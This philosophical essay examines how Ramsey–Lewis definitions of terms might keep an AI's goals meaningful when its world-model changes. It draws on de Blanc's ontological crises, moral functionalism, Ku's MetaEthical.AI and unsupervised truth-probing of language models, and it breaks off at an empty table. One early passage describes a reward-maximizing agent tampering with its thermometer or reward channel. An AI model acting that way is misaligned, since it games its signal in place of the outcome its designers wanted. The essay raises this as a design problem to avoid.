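# Ramsey Sentences as a Way to Define AI Values Across Changing World-Models

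## Goals that lose their meaning, and how a Ramsey sentence defines a term

An ontological crisis arises when an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one and its goal has no clear meaning in the new model. A model's ontology is the set of objects, properties and states it uses to describe the world. A goal about atoms, for example, is well defined only as long as the agent's ontology contains atoms. This problem matters to designers of artificial intelligence (AI) because they want a system to keep learning while still pursuing the goal they gave it.

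One possible remedy comes from the philosophy of science. Over some forty years, Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis developed a way to handle terms that a theory introduces, such as "electron". In Lewis's version, "electron" means whatever plays the role that the theory gives to electrons. If a goal's key terms were defined this way, an agent could search its new model for whatever plays the same role. The central device is the Ramsey sentence, and defining terms with it is called Ramsification.

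### The problem as de Blanc put it

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described the problem in terms of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state or outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred ones. A programmer who writes such a function by hand has to give each state in the agent's ontology a number, and so must understand the ontology. Programmers can usually understand an ontology they designed, but often not one the agent learned from experience. Since an agent that never leaves its hand-built ontology is not very powerful, the natural plan is to start the agent on an ontology that people understand and let it upgrade later.

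The plan fails when the agent upgrades from its old ontology, O₀, to a new one, O₁. The utility function U: O₀ → ℝ is defined only on states of O₀, so it assigns no number to a state of O₁. The agent now believes that the world is in some state of O₁ but has no ranking of those states. It cannot make plans until somebody, or some procedure, extends U to the new ontology.

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. The programmer defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental, and its new ontology may not refer to them at all. Its utility would then be undefined, because utility depends on temperature, which is defined in terms of atoms.

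Quantum physics has a good notion of temperature, but the agent's utility function has no connection to it. A physicist can see that the old and new notions concern the same quantity, and the agent needs the rule the physicist uses to recognize this.

People go through something similar. The entry on the subject at LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI safety, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and must rebuild the goals that came from that view of life. According to the entry, the worst case for an AI system is that it keeps acting on its obsolete goals. The entry also warns that a change of ontology could go undetected until something goes wrong.

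De Blanc considers defining the utility function only over percepts (the inputs from the agent's sensors), but finds this unsatisfactory. Such a function would survive every change of ontology, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same however the agent's picture of the world changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, works this way in that it always tries to maximize the values arriving in its reward channel. De Blanc objects that an agent's builders care about the changes it makes in its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The signal also comes from a system outside the utility function, which the agent may try to manipulate. A thermostat agent of this kind could do as well by tampering with the thermometer as by heating the room. Its goal has to be about the room, so it has to use terms that a better theory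 may drop.

### Building a Ramsey sentence

Philosophers of science call such terms theoretical terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) describes one common account, on which a theoretical term gets its meaning from the laws of a theory. For example, nobody can measure a force without relying on some law of mechanics, and a gas thermometer can measure temperature only if the ideal gas law holds.

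A toy theory with three sentences is enough to show how the method works.

- Electrons have charge.
- Things with charge tickle you.
- Electrons cause lightning.

A listener who knows every word in the theory except "electron" and "charge" has only the theory as a clue to what those two words mean. "Electron" and "charge" are the theoretical terms. The words the listener already understands, which are "tickle", "cause", "lightning", "you" and the logical words, are the old terms.

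It helps to turn both new words into names of properties, so that being an electron becomes having electronhood. The theory then runs: everything with electronhood has charge, everything with charge tickles you, and everything with electronhood causes lightning. Now put a variable in place of each new name and leave the old terms alone:

Everything with x₁ has x₂, everything with x₂ tickles you, and everything with x₁ causes lightning.

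This is not yet true or false, because x₁ and x₂ stand for nothing in particular. It is a form with two blanks. A pair of properties that makes it true when put into the blanks is a pair of role-fillers (Lewis's word for the whole set is a "realization" of the theory). The last step is to add the existential quantifiers, the logician's "there are":

There are properties x₁ and x₂ such that everything with x₁ has x₂, everything with x₂ tickles you, and everything with x₁ causes lightning.

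That is the Ramsey sentence of the theory. It contains none of the new words, so a listener who knows only the old ones can understand it. Any further claim about electrons has to go inside the same quantifiers. "There is an electron in my pocket" becomes "There are properties x₁ and x₂ such that", followed by all three clauses and then "and something in my pocket has x₁". Without the three clauses, it would mean only that something in my pocket has some property.

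In general, let t be the list of theoretical terms, o the list of old terms and x a list of variables as long as t. Then:

- The theory: T(t, o)
- Its Ramsey sentence: ∃x T(x, o)
- Its Carnap sentence: ∃x T(x, o) → T(t, o)
- Lewis's definition: t = the unique x such that T(x, o)

The Carnap sentence is the conditional "if anything plays the roles, then the things named by t do." Together, the Ramsey and Carnap sentences are logically equivalent to the theory. The Ramsey sentence alone entails every consequence of the theory that uses only old terms. The Carnap sentence just ties the new terms to the roles, and the only statements in old terms that it entails by itself are truths of logic.

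### What Ramsey, Carnap and Lewis wanted from it

In *Theories*, Ramsey (1929) argued that a science can do without definitions of its theoretical terms. He imagined a man who moves among three places, opens and shuts his eyes, and sees blue or red. The man's theory is that the first place is always blue and the second alternates between blue and red, while the colour of the third follows no law he has found. Ramsey says the man can define "the third place is blue now" in terms of his own experiences, but only with complicated and arbitrary definitions. For instance, the man might stipulate that the third place is red except when he has seen it blue. If he later discovers that its colour follows a cycle, the new law is false under his definition, and he cannot add it without changing the meaning of the whole theory.

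Ramsey left the theory's terms undefined, put existential quantifiers in front, and compared the result to a story that begins "Once upon a time". We can reason about the characters and add to the story without identifying them with anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) calls the paper thoroughly instrumentalistic, meaning that for Ramsey a theory's factual content lies only in its consequences for the facts it was meant to explain.

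Carnap wanted to separate truths of meaning from truths of fact. But a theory's axioms both give a term like "electron" its meaning and describe the world, and the philosopher Carl Hempel had almost persuaded him that nobody could separate the two. Carnap's solution was to divide these jobs between the Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence. Psillos (2000), in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, recounts that Carnap presented the existential form of a theory as his own idea in 1955, and later found it in his copy of Ramsey's book, underlined in his own hand. Carnap allowed more than one set of things to play the roles a theory describes, because he wanted to leave the meaning of its terms partly open so that physicists could go on adding postulates.

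Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, turned the device into a method of definition. He called the result a vindication of theoretical terms because, if the theory is true, its terms name real things and we understand those terms as well as we understood the old ones. Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, explains that if, according to a theory, mass does so-and-so, then "mass" means whatever quantity does so-and-so. Lewis also dropped Carnap's assumption that the old terms belong to a separate language of observation. For Lewis, an old term is any term people understood before the theory was introduced, whether or not it relates to the senses.

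On Lewis's account, the "bridge laws" that link an old theory to a new one follow from the new theory if it is strong enough, which matters a good deal for goals. Most philosophers had thought that scientists must posit these laws as extra assumptions. Suppose physiologists posit a hormone, defined as whatever substance is secreted by certain cells and regulates certain reactions. Biochemists later find that a substance with a known formula is the only one that does both. It then follows from the definition and the discovery that the hormone is that substance.

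### Lewis's rules for imperfect cases

The definition refers to the unique x, but there may not be one. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains the possibilities with a detective who tells the people gathered in a country house how X, Y and Z murdered Mr. Body. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, and anyone who accepts the facts must accept this.

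If no three people fit the story, even nearly, the names don't refer to anyone. Lewis's scientific example is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, and that we now say without hesitation doesn't exist.

Suppose instead that the story is equally true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of Green, White and Scarlet. The Carnap sentence assigns the names to one of the two trios without specifying which. Lewis disagrees with Carnap and holds that the names refer to nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" refers to nothing because Mars has two moons. This rule is harsh. Lewis defends it by saying that scientists who propose a theory expect only one set of things to fit it, and that he knows of no good reason why they should not. He doesn't prove that this expectation will be met, and critics have objected that Ramsey sentences are far too easily true. Lewis does point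 out that a stronger theory is less likely to have several sets of role-fillers but more likely to have none.

If the detective makes one small mistake, such as putting Y in the attic at 11:17 instead of 11:37, then strictly the story is true of nobody. In 1970 Lewis raised this kind of case but set it aside for simplicity, suggesting that one might treat a slightly weaker theory as the one that really introduces the terms. By 1972 he had a rule that the terms name the things that come nearest to filling the roles, provided that one set comes nearer than all others and comes near enough. He did not say how near is near enough, remarking only that the notion is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand", and he again set the complication aside.

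An agent in an ontological crisis can hardly ignore the problem of near role-fillers, things that only approximately fit the roles its old model describes. It has given up that model because it now believes the model is false, so it should expect near role-fillers at best. One possible way to avoid this is to let the terms take their meaning from the current version of the theory instead of the original. Lewis considered this, saw drawbacks to either choice, and did not settle on one. Someone designing a goal has more reason to choose, since a goal defined by the latest theory can drift with every revision. Keeping the original theory as the definition keeps the goal fixed, but then everything depends on the rule for near role-fillers, which is the least developed part of Lewis's account.

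### What the method promises for values

The agent with the thermostat's job could have a goal about whatever quantity evens out between bodies in contact, makes the mercury in a thermometer rise, and melts ice when it is high enough. Both the classical model and the quantum model contain something that does all this. The agent can work out what it is, and its goal then refers to that, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee quantum physics.

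The promise holds only if "Mercury", "ice" and "contact" keep their meaning while the model changes, because only these old terms tie the role to the world. If the new ontology has no place for them either, the agent is looking for something that stands in unknown relations to unknown things. De Blanc's own proposal, which translates the goal by matching the structures of the two models, treats the symbols that pass through the agent's sensors and motors as fixed, and he leaves open what to do when the hardware changes. Those symbols could serve as a machine's old terms without bringing back the goal over percepts, since the goal would concern whatever produces the readings. But they are a much smaller vocabulary than the rich and varied one Lewis relied on, and he said he would not be surprised if anyone who tried to manage with observation terms alone ran into trouble with multiple realizations.

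A designer could Ramsify either the thing valued or the attitude of valuing. In the first case, the designer could define "diamond" as whatever plays the diamond role in our theory of materials, or "happiness" as whatever plays the happiness role in our theory of the mind, and set the agent to promote that. In the second case, the designer could follow Lewis, who argued that everyday psychology works like a theory, made up of the platitudes everyone knows about how mental states relate to stimuli, to behaviour and to one another, and that belief, desire and pain are whatever states occupy the roles it describes. Valuing could likewise be defined as the state that plays the right part in how people choose. The agent's goal would then be to promote whatever people value, and the designer would not need a list of valued things.

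Defining "diamond" and defining "valuing" solve different problems. A definition of diamond doesn't help if diamonds were the wrong thing to ask for. A definition of valuing can locate people's values in a new model of the brain, but the things they value may still belong to an abandoned ontology. The believer who has lost faith may still have an intact and easily identified state of valuing, but it was directed at the will of God.

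## The case for defining values by their role

People seldom give up on something they care about just because science has revised their picture of it. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, point out that when physicists discovered that atoms could be split, the sensible decision was to relax the requirement that atoms be indivisible, rather than conclude that there were no atoms. June Ku, who has written a formal theory of ethics for AI, takes the same view of consciousness. If it turns out to be physical, we can conclude that it differs from what we first thought, rather than that it doesn't exist. Ku adds that our values depend on this choice, because someone who cares only about pleasure and suffering, and who decides that consciousness doesn't exist, seems committed to the view that nothing matters.

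Role definitions make sense of this habit. Under a role definition, what we find is the thing we were talking about if it does enough of what we thought that thing did. An AI designer has to turn the habit into a procedure, which needs some terms that keep their meaning while everything else changes. De Blanc, Jackson and Pettit, and Ku each rely on different terms.

### Matching two models by their structure

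De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent outputs a motor symbol, such as "move left", the model moves to a state, and that state produces a sensor symbol, which the agent reads. A model consists of a transition matrix Tˣ for each motor symbol x, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and an output matrix A, which gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state.

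The translation is a map φ from the states of the new ontology O₁ to those of the old ontology O₀. It assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, so that a new state can count as partly one old state and partly another. Composing the old utility function with this map gives a utility function on the new ontology, U∘φ. The utility of a new state s is the weighted average

(U∘φ)(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) U(r)

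where r runs over the old states.

De Blanc requires that φ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them state for state, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so. He expects a near match because both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other model.

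De Blanc doesn't mention Ramsey, but dropping the labels has much the same effect as replacing theoretical terms with variables. Each state is then defined only by which states it leads to under which actions, and by what the agent senses there. The motor and sensor symbols stay fixed and serve as the old terms.

To find φ, he also looks for a second map, from old states to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other through these maps. For example, to predict the result of an action in O₁, the agent can translate its current state into O₀, apply the old transition matrix and translate the result back. This should give close to what O₁ predicts directly. The readings should also agree, with A₀φ close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

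De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). This is zero when the distributions p and q are the same, and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. Summing it over the columns of each matrix, he looks for the maps that minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The two output terms here follow his description in words. His printed formula multiplies each by an extra matrix, and the dimensions don't match.

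He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search, which improves a random starting guess by small steps, ten times. The searches stopped at several different solutions, and the best of them was this:

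| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

Most people would say the agent should still go to the right end. The sensors explain much of the success in reaching this answer. If φ mapped the new right end to a place in the middle of the old corridor, the old model would rule out the sensor reading the agent gets there, and the divergence would be infinite.

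The same map would work less well for a goal about the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the map would give utility 1 to the fourth of the five places and 0.496 to the third, so the agent would stand one step from the right end. That is reasonable if the programmer meant "next to the right end" and wrong if the programmer meant "third from the left". Both descriptions refer to the same place in a corridor of four, so the old model's structure doesn't determine which one the programmer meant.

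De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but an agent that starts in the middle of the new corridor returns there with probability only 0.276, because the old corridor has no middle position to represent it.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to finite models of this kind, and the computation becomes intractable for large ones. His argument that two models of one reality must resemble each other is more convincing for corridor models than for models of physics. Classical and quantum models can predict the same thermometer readings while dividing up the world in very different ways, and he reports no experiment on a change that large.

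### Rightness as a role

De Blanc's agent needs a utility function before it can translate anything. A designer who wants an AI to do what is right may not be able to write a utility function for that, but moral functionalism offers a way to define the goal by its role. According to Jackson and Pettit, "right" names the property that plays the rightness role in folk morality, meaning people's beliefs about what is right and wrong, how to reason about it and how moral opinions affect behaviour.

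They divide folk morality into three kinds of clause. Input clauses lead from nonmoral descriptions to moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong". Internal clauses connect moral terms with one another; most people would accept, for instance, that the best available act is always permissible. Output clauses concern what people do. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

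Let T(M₁, …, Mₙ) be all of these clauses joined together, where the M's are the moral terms. Putting variables in their place gives a definition of "right":

y is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [y has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

Here xᵢ is the variable that replaced rightness. Everything to the right of "if and only if" is in nonmoral language, so the old terms are words like "killing", "suffering", "promise" and "belief". The formula is more permissive than Lewis's definition because it allows more than one set of properties to fit. If two sets fit, an act with either set's candidate for rightness would count as right.

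Jackson and Pettit's main argument draws on how philosophers debate utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Critics object that it would sometimes approve of punishing the innocent, that it forbids us to do less than the best however great the burden, and that nobody could live by it. These objections concern the input, internal and output clauses respectively. Jackson and Pettit say that if utilitarians answered all of them, it would be "game over", because nothing would be left to show. Moral functionalism explains this, because answering the objections would show that the utilitarians' property plays the role that gives "right" its meaning.

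They also use the formula to explain why two acts exactly alike in every nonmoral respect must be alike morally, a principle nearly all philosophers accept. The principle follows if rightness has a definition in nonmoral terms.

A common objection is that "impermissible" keeps its meaning while we argue about whether some kind of killing is impermissible, so the disputed clauses cannot give the word its meaning. If that were correct, no list of clauses would capture a designer's goal. Jackson and Pettit reply by asking what else could fix the meaning. They argue that intending to use the word as other people do isn't enough, since that leaves open what those people mean. They also reject the idea that moral words name special properties that only moral language can describe, arguing that we have no reason to think anything has such properties and no good account of how we could know about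 them.

Jackson and Pettit don't discuss what happens to the definition when physics changes, but judging by the formula, it can often stay the same. Quantum mechanics changes our account of what a killing consists of at the smallest scale, but killings still happen and are still typically wrong. An agent that moves to a quantum ontology can therefore keep its definition of "right" as long as it can recognize killings, promises and suffering in the new model.

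That condition is harder for a machine to meet than for a person. De Blanc's agent receives a sensor symbol in the same form whatever it believes, but it has to locate suffering in its new model before it can apply the definition. The designer could also define the mental words by their roles, much as Lewis does in his account of everyday psychology. The definition would then have layers, each depending on the one below it, with stimuli and behaviour at the bottom.

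Defining values by their role also requires choosing whose morality supplies the role. Present-day folk morality contains inconsistencies, so Jackson and Pettit prefer "mature folk morality", the theory people would converge on after reflection. They accept that people may never converge. If people ended up with several similar theories, some moral disagreements would be merely verbal. A designer who chose mature folk morality would avoid building in the mistakes of the present version, but the agent would then have to work out the role as well as what fills it.

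### Finding values in a brain

In the MetaEthical.AI project, Ku looks for values in brains instead of in shared moral beliefs. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (Ku, 2019) outlines how to construct an ethical goal for an AI from a mathematical model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Ku assumes a complete low-level model and unlimited computing power. The model is causal in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, meaning it represents how events depend on one another and what would change if someone intervened.

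Such a model contains brain states and transitions between them, none of them labelled as beliefs or desires. The first step in Ku's procedure is to find the decision algorithm that the brain implements. A decision algorithm has credences (degrees of belief), preferences and rules for reaching decisions. A function maps the brain's states to the algorithm's states, and it must lead to the same decision whether one runs the brain and then translates the result, or translates the starting brain state and then runs the algorithm. De Blanc's transition terms measure how closely a similar condition holds between two world-models.

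Many algorithms might pass this test, so Ku prefers the one that best compresses the brain's causal workings, has coherent probabilities, chooses suitable means to its ends and explains as much of the brain's behaviour as possible.

Ku applies the method of Ramsey and Lewis here. "Belief" and "preference" are the theoretical terms, the theory is roughly that of a rational decision-maker, and brain states fill the roles. Ku writes that physical states "get to count as intentional states when they play the right role". An intentional state is one that is about something, as beliefs and desires are. To specify the roles, Ku draws on David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation and on Daniel Dennett's idea of explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as rational. The old terms at this stage are the states and causal relations of the model that Ku takes as input.

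Ku starts with the values a brain has now and seeks its rational utility function, the one its decision algorithm would reach by deciding better according to its own standards. Those standards include higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. The procedure simulates all possible continuations of the person and combines their utility functions, giving more weight to continuations that are more likely, better satisfy the person's standards, and remain closer to being the same agent.

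A reader asked how to tell a distortion from a value, since what one person considers a bias may be a matter of taste to another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria. Those criteria can be criticized too, but only in light of the person's other criteria.

The rational utility function is still expressed in the brain's own terms, so the next step is to replace those terms with what they refer to in the world. Ku thinks the simplest minds refer only to their own sensory states. A mind refers to outside things once the best explanation of its reasoning attributes to it thoughts such as "the cause of this and that sensory state". This again defines things by their role, with sensory states and the notions of logic and causation as the old terms. De Blanc's sensor symbols are a similar base, though he never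 uses them to define anything in the world.

Finally, a social welfare function combines the utilities of different people into a compromise, something like their centre of gravity. A reader pointed out that it produced only a ranking of outcomes, which doesn't determine whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and proposed that the utility functions rank lotteries over outcomes.

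Another comment, relevant to ontological crises, was that the compromise depends on how the ontology divides up outcomes, because merging two outcomes that everyone regards as the same changes the distances between people's rankings. Suppose distance is the number of pairs that two people rank in opposite orders. If one prefers tea to coffee and the other coffee to tea, the distance is one. If a new ontology splits coffee into two kinds that neither person tells apart, the distance becomes two, though neither has changed their mind. Ku replied that this first version takes the world's ontology as given, perhaps by an oracle or by the AI's own world-model. MetaEthical.AI could be run again after each change of ontology, but the compromise might differ each time.

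Someone else wondered whether the closest structural match in the real world might be something people don't want to refer to, since their models may not match the world well. Ku comes nearest to answering this in the discussion of consciousness, where Ku would rather read someone as often right than as almost always wrong, unless there is a compelling reason not to. Favouring interpretations that make more of what people say true is a good guide to what they mean, but it doesn't guarantee the right interpretation.

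The longest exchange began with a thermostat whose switch might be wired to a heater or to an air conditioner. A reader pointed out that we can't say what the thermostat's goal is until we know which, and argued that the role of a human desire must likewise extend outside the head. Ku answered with the account of reference above, in which a mind's reasoning determines what would count as the referent and facts about the world determine what the referent is. The reader accepted much of this but worried that a being with perfect knowledge of physics could predict a person's behaviour better than any psychologist, without mentioning beliefs or desires. Ku attributes a belief because it gives a better explanation, and the reader asked, "better explanation for whom?" The reader wanted such a being to model people by people's own standards of what counts as a belief or a desire.

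The thread ends there, but Ku's preference for compression partly answers the question, since a short description of a brain is short for everybody. However, Ku also wants the algorithm to explain as much as possible, and more detail generally makes a description longer. Somebody has to decide how much extra length to accept for more detail, and a different decision could lead the algorithm to attribute different values to the same brain.

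Ku has written the whole procedure as computer code, partly to avoid the vagueness and ambiguity of ordinary prose. Ku estimated that about 42% of the procedures in the code had an automated test. Nobody could run the code on a real brain, because the computation would grow at a rate Ku describes as "super-duper exponentially exponential".

### Who uses Ramsey's method by name

Few writings on AI mention Ramsification or the Ramsey–Lewis method. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team that included Ku, mentions Ramsification in a proposal to find concepts inside machine-learning models by looking for features that stand in the right relations to one another. Hänni learned of Ramsification from a talk by Ku and knew of no other presentation of it that allows for error. He also compares the proposal to the part of MetaEthical.AI that picks out a brain's decision algorithm. A reader trying to understand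 MetaEthical.AI used the phrase "Ramsey-Lewis method" for how it finds what a brain's terms refer to. There may be other examples, but these all stem from Ku's work.

None of them uses the method to carry a goal from one ontology to another. Ku assumes that the ontology is given, and Hänni looks for concepts in a model as it stands. De Blanc addresses a change of ontology, but he uses simulation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Using Ramsey sentences to resolve an ontological crisis therefore means combining ideas that these writers developed for different purposes.

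## The objection that too many things fill the role

Lewis's definition works only if a single set of things fills the roles, and he thought scientists could reasonably expect that of a good theory. The mathematician Max Newman had given a reason to doubt this in his 1928 review of Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. Russell argued in the book that we know the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, but not the properties and relations that have this structure. Demopoulos and Friedman (1985) revived Newman's argument in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* and turned it against Ramsey sentences, since Russell was in effect stating all scientific knowledge in that form.

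### Newman's argument

The toy theory of electrons already has the problem. Its Ramsey sentence requires only that some pair of properties, x₁ and x₂, can replace electronhood and charge in three clauses, each of which begins "everything with". If any set of things counts as a property, however mixed, then the empty set can serve as both x₁ and x₂. Nothing belongs to the empty set, so none of the three clauses has an exception, and the Ramsey sentence is true.

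Adding "something has x₁" doesn't help much. If anything both tickles you and causes lightning, the set containing just that thing fills both roles. The longer Ramsey sentence therefore amounts to the claim that something tickles you and causes lightning, which we could have made without mentioning electrons.

Newman argued that any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are enough of them. For example, we can give seven spoons the structure of a seven-person family tree. We assign one person to each spoon and define a relation that holds between two spoons whenever the first spoon's person is a parent of the second's. So if we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things the world contains.

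Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, proved exactly when a Ramsey sentence is true. He divides objects into observable and unobservable ones, and replaces every term that applies to unobservable objects with a variable, including terms that relate the two kinds. The Ramsey sentence is then true if and only if the theory holds in some mathematical structure whose observable part matches the world's and which has as many unobservable objects as the world does. The proof pairs off the structure's unobservable objects with the real ones and copies the relations across. For example, Ketland considers the theory that instants of time are ordered like the real numbers. After Ramsification, the Ramsey sentence is only the claim that some things stand in some relation with that ordering, which is true of any world with enough things in it.

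Philosophers disagree about how much damage the objection does. Cruse (2005), in *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization*, argues that the most defensible realism about Ramsey sentences doesn't need the premises that make that realism collapse. Lewis could also have kept "cause" as an old term even where it relates unobservable things. This helps, because spoons don't cause lightning just because somebody assigns them the role. But the toy theory also keeps "cause" as an old term, and a contrived set still fills its roles.

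For an agent with a goal, the objection is more serious than a problem about meaning. If many things fill the role of "happiness", Lewis's rule leaves the agent without a goal, and under Carnap's rule the agent might promote any of them.

### Two states that trade places

An invented example, much simpler than de Blanc's corridor, shows how this could happen. A card lies in a sealed box. The agent can turn it over but never see it. Its old model has two hidden states, *a* (face up) and *b* (face down), and one action, which swaps them. The sensor gives the same reading in both. The programmer wants the card face up, so U(a) = 1 and U(b) = 0. The agent then adopts a new model with states *c* and *d* that behave in exactly the same way. There are two perfect translations:

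| Translation | State *c* becomes | State *d* becomes | Utility of *c* | Utility of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | *a* | *b* | 1 | 0 |
| Swap | *b* | *a* | 0 | 1 |

Under either map, turning the card and then translating gives the same result as translating and then turning the card. The sensor readings agree too, so every term in de Blanc's matching formula is zero for both maps. Yet the maps give the agent opposite goals, and which goal it gets depends on where the search happens to start.

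The agent might remember that someone put the card in face up, which would break the tie. De Blanc's formula doesn't use such beliefs, and his corridor example avoids the problem only because the sensors can distinguish the corridor's ends. Large models probably have few perfect symmetries of this kind, but the designer would have to check for them.

Michael Smith raised a similar worry about moral terms in *The Moral Problem* (1994), which he called the permutation problem. If our beliefs about two moral terms have the same form once variables replace the terms, the definitions don't determine which property each term refers to.

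### Allowing only natural candidates

In a reply he developed in the 1980s, Lewis argued that only some properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another, and the laws of nature involve such properties. Having a certain charge is natural, for example, while being either a spoon or a river isn't. If the best role-filler has to be natural as well as fit the theory, nearly all of Newman's candidates are ruled out.

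Newman had anticipated a reply like Lewis's appeal to naturalness. As Demopoulos and Friedman recount, Russell could have said that he meant the *important* relation with the right structure. Newman answered that we would know nothing about the competing relations except which things they connect, so we could not rank them by importance. Importance would have to be one of the world's basic, unanalysable qualities, which he thought absurd. Lewis, by contrast, was willing to take naturalness as basic.

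Requiring a relation to be more than a list of pairs excludes nothing, because suitable labels can turn any list into such a relation. Newman imagined four objects, one of which is connected to each of the other three. If we label that one with a Latin letter and the others with Greek letters, two objects are connected exactly when their labels come from different alphabets, which is a relation and not just a list.

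*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) describes one reading on which knowledge of structure is far from trivial, since we know how objects are related, though not which objects they are. This may satisfy a scientist, but it doesn't help the agent with the card, which knows the whole structure and lacks only the fact about which state is which. Naturalness doesn't help that agent either, because *c* and *d* are equally natural. It might help a great deal in other cases, but a designer would need a test of naturalness that a program can run.

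### Searching among learned features

In Hänni's version of Ramsification, new terms get whatever meanings make the theory's sentences wrong in the fewest cases. He suspected that some convoluted meanings would always fit very well, and suggested searching only among the features of a trained neural network, which are the quantities it has learned to compute. Training favours quantities that help with a task, so a feature is more likely than an arbitrary set to match a sensible concept.

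The designer lists some related concepts and writes the relations between them as equations. A loss function measures how badly a proposed assignment of features to concepts breaks those equations, and the program looks for the assignment with the lowest loss. Hänni had no reliable way to list a network's features, so he expected to search a larger set, such as every direction in the space of a network's activations (the numbers it computes at some layer). He admits that this set will almost always contain things that aren't features, so it still includes some of the contrived candidates.

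His main example is a method that Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt published in 2022, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find what a language model treats as true without giving it any labelled answers. They took questions such as "Are cats mammals?", made one text ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and another ending in "No" (x⁻), and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and gives each text a probability p of being true. The probe minimizes the sum, over all questions, of

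[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. The second is small when the probe confidently rejects one of the two. Hänni reads these conditions as a small theory of truth with "truth" Ramsified: a statement and its negation get opposite scores, and one of them scores high. Burns and colleagues found a feature that correlated well with the right answers, but they first had to subtract another feature that fits the same theory, namely whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No".

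Hänni saw that a search for values would face the same difficulty. One could search for a model's preferences by looking for a feature that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, which include the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Ranking gambles by their expected utility satisfies the axioms, but ranking them by the expected value of any other number, such as the number of letters in the outcome's description, satisfies them too, so the axioms alone can't pick out the model's preferences. Hänni suggested fine-tuning or prompting the model to make its preferences more prominent.

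### What the searches found

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the same is true of the conditions for truth. Any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be written as a function h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. If p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. An arbitrary feature therefore gets as low a loss as truth does. They also proved that, for a slightly corrected loss, one can turn any probe into another that has the same loss and gives any chosen answers.

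This is Newman's argument on a small scale, with negation as almost the only old term. The theorems show that bad probes exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, they used the method to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of the language model Chinchilla. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each text, accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, which is chance level. Many of the probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead.

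In another test, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler test, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with the Burns method reproduced her wrong answers about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Farquhar and colleagues predicted that later methods would avoid the banana problem but still fail to distinguish a model's own knowledge from the beliefs of people it can simulate.

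Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to meet this challenge with a further condition. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels D that maximizes

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

Here I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct, and α is a weight. P(D) measures mutual predictability, which is how well the language model can predict each label from all the others. ICM starts with a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and usually keeps a change only if it raises the score. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ICM, the Burns method, and training on human-supplied labels on three tasks with Llama 3 models.

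| Task | Burns method | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
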